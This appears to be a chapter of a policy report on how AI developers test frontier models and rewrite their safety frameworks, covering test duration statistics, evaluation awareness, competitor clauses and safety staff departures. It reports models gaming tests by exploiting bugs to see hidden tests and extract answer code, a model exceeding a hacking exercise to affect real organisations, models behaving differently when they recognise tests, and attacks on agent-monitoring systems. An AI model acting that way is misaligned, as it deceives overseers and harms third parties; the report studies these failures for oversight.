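No other model in the table has a reported interval as long as GPT-4's. The final checks on GPT-4o and o3 were probably hurried. Outside evaluators had more time in 2026 than Apollo had with Sonnet 4.5, but the evaluators and their work were different, so this is only weak evidence of a recovery. New models are also often smaller steps than GPT-4 was. For example, SecureBio found mixed changes in biological abilities from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and no clear jump. A developer can reasonably spend less time testing such an update than a wholly new system, provided that the tests can show which of the two it has built.

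### Late and missing system cards

A developer that publishes its system card on release day lets outsiders judge the tests while the release decision still matters. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card 87 days after releasing the model, and the card for its research agent, Deep Research, 23 days after release. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

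Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and a short model card on 16 April. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment to report on its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 but did not publish a model card until 20 August.

A developer that publishes a card late may have tested the model on time and simply not treated the write-up as urgent. But writing up tests takes little work compared with training a model, so a company that postpones it has at least prioritized the release over outside scrutiny.

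The leading companies seem to have published system cards more promptly since then. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the day it released the model, and the cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are dated the day those models were released. Competition did not prevent this, but the companies may not have been acting out of voluntary caution. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

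### What fewer days do to the evidence

How much a shorter test matters depends on what the testers are looking for. In the simplest case, they want to know how often a model does something harmful. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. After a clean result, the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

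If a team runs 1,000 trials a day and sees no failures, it can conclude after 180 days that the model fails at most once in 60,000 cases. After 7 days, it can conclude only that the model fails at most about once in 2,300. If customers then hold ten million conversations a day, the model could still fail up to about 170 times a day after the longer test and about 4,300 times a day after the shorter one.

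Automated testing can make up for this loss. A team that runs 26,000 automated trials a day will learn as much in a week as the slower team learned in six months. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is therefore reasonable for harms that automated tests can trigger and detect. But the trials have to be independent, and 26 rewordings of one question may provide little more information than a single trial.

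Running more test prompts helps less when the harm is rare. Kaur's example uses a well-known set of 520 harmful requests and a model that responds harmfully either once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. The test is 0.77 times as likely to find no harmful responses at the higher rate as at the lower one. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after such a result, still give the higher one a 44% chance. To distinguish much rarer rates, testers would need more prompts than anyone can realistically run.

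Skilled testers can learn more from each attempt than they would from an ordinary prompt. Kaur imagines an attack method that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails once, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%, which would otherwise take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to establish. Finding such a method may take weeks of trial and error. Hurried testing probably does the most damage by cutting this search short, which fits the tester's memory of discovering some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

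Testers can work quickly when they have a good method to reuse. SecureBio already had a test of whether models would help someone evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. When OpenAI switched off a separate layer of filters, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for such help, though earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. With the filters on, the system had blocked the requests throughout, so the fault was in a second line of defence. SecureBio found it within four days, and before release OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request.

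### Whether testers could see more

Testing has become more thorough since 2023, judged by the access that outside evaluators receive. METR's predecessor never had access to the final GPT-4. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final model, a variant without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also gives some testers early versions and selected results from its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

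Developers also test for more kinds of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo, and devotes 27 pages to whether people can still detect misconduct by reading the model's reasoning. Some outside testing no longer depends on a release date. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

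Still, evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR had to rely on Anthropic for much of its information about Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary for the system card, though METR approved the final text. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, not for unwelcome conclusions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. A company can withdraw voluntary access, so an evaluator has some reason to avoid annoying it.

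Evaluators can also get unclear results even with more tests and better access. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model in the same setup. The model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests and, in one task, extracted code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

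### Tests that models recognise or max out

Once a model has reached the top of a test, running more trials with the same kind of question won't show how much further its abilities go. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on a reasoning test and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. The UK institute built a harder hacking exercise called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that METR was also finding it harder to measure what public models can contribute to AI research.

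Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic examines its models' internal states during automated audits and scores how strongly awareness of a test shapes their behaviour. By this measure, awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

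If a model recognised a random 43% of tests and behaved perfectly in those but normally in the rest, testers could compensate by running about 75% more trials. But a model probably recognises some kinds of test much more easily than others, and scenarios that give it a chance to do something catastrophic may look the most artificial. If it recognises every such scenario, even a million clean results would not show how it would act when the opportunity was real.

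Developers have relied partly on reading a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective with more advanced models, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether the tests support the companies' conclusions

Anthropic learned in the summer of 2026 that a set of tests can miss a lot. METR published its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June. In July the UK institute gave the model a hacking exercise with real internet access and Anthropic's hacking safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

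At that rate, ten runs of the same exercise would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour, so testers with the right scenario did not need six months to find it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in a risk report on 14 August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests.

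METR reviewed that risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

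Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. If Anthropic's power over the text had any effect, it presumably made the review kinder, so the review's criticism deserves more weight than its agreement.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. The argument that a model is safe because it is weak becomes less convincing with each more capable successor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already attributed the low risk from Claude Opus 4 partly to its limited abilities. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 after the period that the August report covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that models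 may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often.

METR has also questioned Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, after studying extensive internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic's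 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had based its reassuring assessment partly on the claim that there was no sustained twofold speed-up.

Thresholds are hard to apply in biology too. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing a team's work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model remained below its threshold for helping with novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic never said what result would have changed it. He doubts that a series of modest increases will reveal a sudden jump before it happens.

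Haste does not explain all of this. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that developers may have just trained their models to do well on alignment tests. A company with no rivals would face the same gap in knowledge, but it could hold its model back until the methods improved, and it would lose less by waiting.

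## How developers rewrote their safety policies

Testing makes a developer more careful only if a bad result changes what the developer does next. A safety framework sets out in advance what the developer will do after such a result. Developers date these policies and usually publish the changes, so anyone can compare the old and new wording, which is rarely possible with testing.

A developer can loosen its safety policy without becoming less careful in practice. Most of the clauses concern models that did not exist when the company wrote them, so it can weaken its promises about future models while improving the safeguards on its current ones, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

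### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Once a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it didn't have them.

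The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. It added this competitor clause in a footnote, 16 months before it dropped the pause commitment.

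Anthropic's other policy changes in October 2024 loosened some rules and tightened others, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left too little time to improve the tests. It also admitted that its latest round had been three days late. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. But Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and it now had to argue that a model was far from each threshold, rather than only run tests chosen in advance.

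In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a small change to its security standard for ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that level, because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Before the change, the only thieves Anthropic did not have to be able to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a novice who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to trick the public model than to get a stolen copy from an engineer. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

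### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the whole earlier policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares its main clauses with the earlier ones.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Do not train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Separate company plans from industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | A lone pause could put less careful developers in front | Loosens |
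| Theft by states | Strong protection required at a higher safety level | Strong protection recommended for the whole industry | One company could hardly achieve it alone | Loosens |
| AI that does AI research | Written case for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold, with no such case required | Earlier thresholds proved ambiguous | Loosens |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required, subject to the competitor clause | Maintained or improved whatever rivals do | They proved feasible at reasonable cost | Tightens slightly |
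| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Assessment of overall risk every three to six months, including some internal models | More openness about decisions | Tightens |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | Public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" | Pressure on the company to make progress | Tightens slightly |
| External review | Some outside advice | Public review of some risk reports by independent experts | More accountability | Tightens |

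Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The new policy removed this threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to decide when a model had crossed it.

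Williams and Freund describe a less obvious change in the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might give the same result if everyone knew exactly what every developer was doing. But developers know little about their rivals' unreleased models, and when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic is more likely to go ahead with weaker safeguards under the new rule.

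In return, Anthropic has to explain more. In each risk report, it must state whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models are about as dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both the board and the trust that can elect most of the directors must approve the report. Outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version and can criticise the company in public. These rules limit secrecy, but Anthropic can still release a model after reporting that the risk is unacceptably high.

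Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy required external review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. METR's reviews of the 2026 reports went further than the policy required at the time.

One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to develop, by January 2027, a method of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters that matched the combined efforts of outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run on its biological filters between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but this goal at least had a deadline and a standard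 of comparison.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 describes when Anthropic will let competitors' behaviour determine its own. It calls models "highly capable" if they could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams, and for now Anthropic judges this by the models' effect on AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead.
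- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix does not promise a delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless. The prediction was about that situation, which also gives a developer the strongest reason to be less cautious. The first promise will seldom apply if a lead can vanish in eight days, as Anthropic's did in November. The second does not apply if even one careless company has a highly capable model.

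Conditional promises can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can keep both firms restrained when neither would risk restraint alone. But this depends on each firm knowing what the other is doing, and Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### The argument over the dropped promise

Anthropic gives competition as the reason for its most important change. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research and influence events. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan telling TIME that, with AI advancing so fast, it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives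 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed doubts that one company could slow down without regulation.

The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before it had paused and been overtaken by a rival, because it expected that keeping the promise would become too damaging. This is evidence that expected competition can weaken a commitment before anyone tests it.

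The race models also don't fully support the claim that a lone pause helps nobody. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat. But the model includes no special benefit from having a careful company in the lead, and that benefit is a large part of Anthropic's case.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, explains it differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says it was mainly meant to correct design flaws and was not a response to a sudden discovery that regulation was unlikely. The worst flaw, in his view, was that the old policy put pressure on the staff who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold to find that it hadn't. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point,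 and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky doubts that a long pause by Anthropic would have persuaded anyone else to stop. More than nine months after the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its evidence about biological weapons was still ambiguous. He expects that most people would have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm if it had halted development on such evidence. He thinks a lone pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want Anthropic to promise one in advance.

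Karnofsky also writes that he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. This does not fully match the policy he led, which attributes its main change to "a collective action problem". But rivals matter in both accounts, because Karnofsky says slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry would do the same.

Karnofsky's best example of the old policy working is an argument for strict requirements. Blocking attempts to misuse Claude for weapons required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved its level of protection without a policy much like the old one. But he argues that fear of embarrassment was enough to produce this effect, without an unbreakable promise. That may be right, but a company has less to be embarrassed about if it misses a goal it has called optional.

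Many critics were angrier about what Anthropic had let people believe. One said employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression, though he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and had not corrected people who took it as binding.

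The documents support part of each side's case. Anyone who read the footnotes could have known that the promise had exceptions, and Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. But Anthropic put the promise in the main text and the exception in a footnote, so it could expect people to remember the promise. If the critics are right about what staff said, many employees had misunderstood it too. The commitment was probably weaker in 2023 than people thought. If so, removing it reduced Anthropic's actual caution by less than the wording suggests.

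Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They write that Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when that was false. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a famous promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and an alarming risk report will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

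Their strongest objection is that Anthropic could easily have promised more. It could have set a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum budget for its roadmap, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. None of these commitments would have forced it to stop while rivals continued, so the argument about pausing alone does not explain why the company left them out.

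### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Version and date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefines the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it | Mostly clarifies |
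| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightens |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Raises the AI research threshold; limits who must see complete risk reports; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction | Mostly loosens |

The sentence on pausing has become fairly strong. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover. This is still only a stated intention. However, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company acted on its own in November and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part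 2* (2026).

The change to the weapons threshold is hard to classify. Before May, a model crossed the threshold if it gave significant help towards a weapon far more destructive than Covid. Now the weapon only has to be about as destructive as Covid, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must also be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, which makes it harder to reach.

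The AI research threshold matters more, because it determines when the strongest parts of the policy apply. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that this meant doubling the rate of AI progress, which is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means achieving two years' gain, which is 81-fold, in one year.

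Version 3.1 compared progress with what would have happened without much help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Threefold progress takes two years to produce a ninefold gain, so AI has doubled the rate, which is enough for that part of the test in version 3.1. It is not enough in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. This reason is coherent, but the change still lets AI do much more of the company's research before the threshold applies.

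Version 3.4 also weakened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and had said those readers could object if the public version hid too much. It now has to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its rapid growth and the need to keep the most sensitive information within a smaller group.

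Four months later Anthropic decided that it had met even the stricter threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through successive drafts of the company's prospectus. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had probably not met the threshold. METR, using private figures from the August risk report, had calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which is so close to 2 that small changes in the definition can decide the result.

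This is the first sign that dropping the pause commitment may have practical consequences. The threshold is close to the one at which Karnofsky thought the old policy would require protection against state-backed thieves. He believed Anthropic could achieve that protection in time only by pausing or doing something similar. The old rule might not yet have applied, since the decision concerns expected models, but under that policy the company would now be preparing to pause, looking for a way to avoid pausing, or getting ready to use the policy's exception. The present policy calls for comprehensive records of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and published reports with external review, but it does not require Anthropic to pause.

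### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Like Anthropic, OpenAI set a level of risk at which it would stop developing a model. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

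On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times investigation into its testing, OpenAI replaced this framework and added a competitor clause. Under this clause, OpenAI might reduce the safeguards it required of itself if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

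These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, and OpenAI must announce any change it makes under the clause. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the number of dangerous systems grows, since each additional one makes less difference. The last condition also makes OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then lower its own to 4. If every careful company had the same clause, all of them could drop to just above 3 and still meet this condition.

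In the new framework, OpenAI also stopped formally tracking persuasion and left it to the company's usage rules. Steven Adler noticed that OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, except those whose weights it planned to release, and that it had not listed this among its changes. The Financial Times' sources had accused OpenAI of neglecting this kind of test, among others. In other respects OpenAI became more careful. It began to study whether models might hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, and it promised to halt the development of any model with critical abilities until it had worked out what safeguards the model would need. OpenAI kept a version of the promise that Anthropic later dropped, though the competitor clause applies to critical abilities as well as high ones.

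### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defined levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. If a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company said it would pause development or release, or run more precise tests to make sure the model did not reach the level without them.

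In the second version, of February 2025, Google recommended a specific level of security for each dangerous ability, but addressed the recommendations to the industry as a whole. It said that the measures might protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. Anthropic made much the same distinction a year later. In September 2025, Google published a third version. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, paid more attention to models that might resist human control, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

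All three leading developers introduced or widened a competitor clause between October 2024 and April 2025. They may have been responding to the same competition, but METR, which helped to invent these policies, had already advised developers in 2023 to leave themselves room to continue if reckless rivals went ahead. METR also said that a company using this exception should tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement but not an admission that its work is no longer safe, and Google's clause mentions neither.

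In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model with critical risk and not to release any with high risk. A model has critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that nobody could cause with existing tools. A separate clause about competitors is hardly necessary, because once a rival releases an equally dangerous model, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe.

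xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final policy within three months, and produced it in August. One of its conditions for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to be dishonest. A written threshold does not show much caution if almost any usable product could pass it.

### Which year to compare with

No AI company had a framework of this kind before September 2023, so every policy described here is stricter than anything that bound the same company in 2022. Several are looser than what the company promised in 2023. Whether the policies show progress or retreat therefore depends on which year they are compared with.

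Both starting points are valid, but for different questions. The prediction was that developers would become less careful as competition grew, which it mostly did after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. If written policies were the only evidence, the prediction would fail for 2023, when competition was already increasing and developers began making new safety promises. It fits better from October 2024, when the leading companies started making those promises conditional on each other's behavior.

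Models also changed during these years. A chatbot that can barely help with biology needs few safeguards, so a developer with no framework in 2021 was not necessarily very careless. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons were far stronger in 2026 than in 2023, and Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 did not lower any of them. But the company did loosen its promises about the most dangerous models, which could make it less cautious where caution matters most.

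The first promises may also have been unusually strong because developers did not expect them to require much sacrifice. Anthropic wrote its pause commitment when the condition for pausing seemed distant and dropped the commitment when that condition came near. If developers tend to promise most when they expect to give up least, the promises of 2023 overstate how cautious they were, and the later weakening of the wording overstates how much caution they lost. A fairer measure would be how much each company was willing to give up when a promise became hard to keep.

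### Why developers cannot simply withdraw

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had chosen. This second promise makes no exception for when rivals are less careful, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy unless the company defines its thresholds quite loosely. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

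California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how they follow the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the law probably relies more on publicity and legal trouble than on the fine.

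SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and does not require them to pause, so a developer can weaken its framework as long as it does so openly. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate compliance document and still calls its scaling policy a "voluntary framework", which leaves the company freer to rewrite its most ambitious promises.

An early dispute showed why a company might want such a separation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long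 periods. Whoever was right, legal liability encourages companies to word their promises more vaguely as well as to keep them.

The European Union goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge that its risks are within that limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate.

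European regulators can challenge a developer that sets its risk limits absurdly high, a power that California's law does not clearly give its own regulators. But companies still draft those limits first, and nobody has settled how much risk is too much. In late 2026, a developer could not legally abandon its framework or rewrite it in secret, but it could still redefine a threshold so that its next model fell below it.

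## What departures and dismissals of safety staff show

Safety staff see how a company applies its safety framework, which outsiders can read but rarely see in use. After leaving, some publicly describe what they saw. The table groups the best-known cases since 2023 by what each person said at the time. The last column shows whether the person blamed a race with other developers.

| Group | Person, company and date | Main reason or dispute | Blamed a race? |
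|---|---|---|---|
| Left over safety or commercial priorities | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Yes |
| | Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products ahead of safety | No |
| | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| | Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | A military contract | No |
| | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Racing to build superintelligence | Yes |
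| Left for another stated reason | John Schulman, OpenAI, August 2024 | Wanted to do more alignment research | No |
| | Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Wanted independence | No |
| | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Wanted work closer to his values | No |
| Gave no detailed reason | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | An unnamed personal project | No |
| Dismissed | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Sharing information | No |
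| | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Handling of information | No |

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led it with Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

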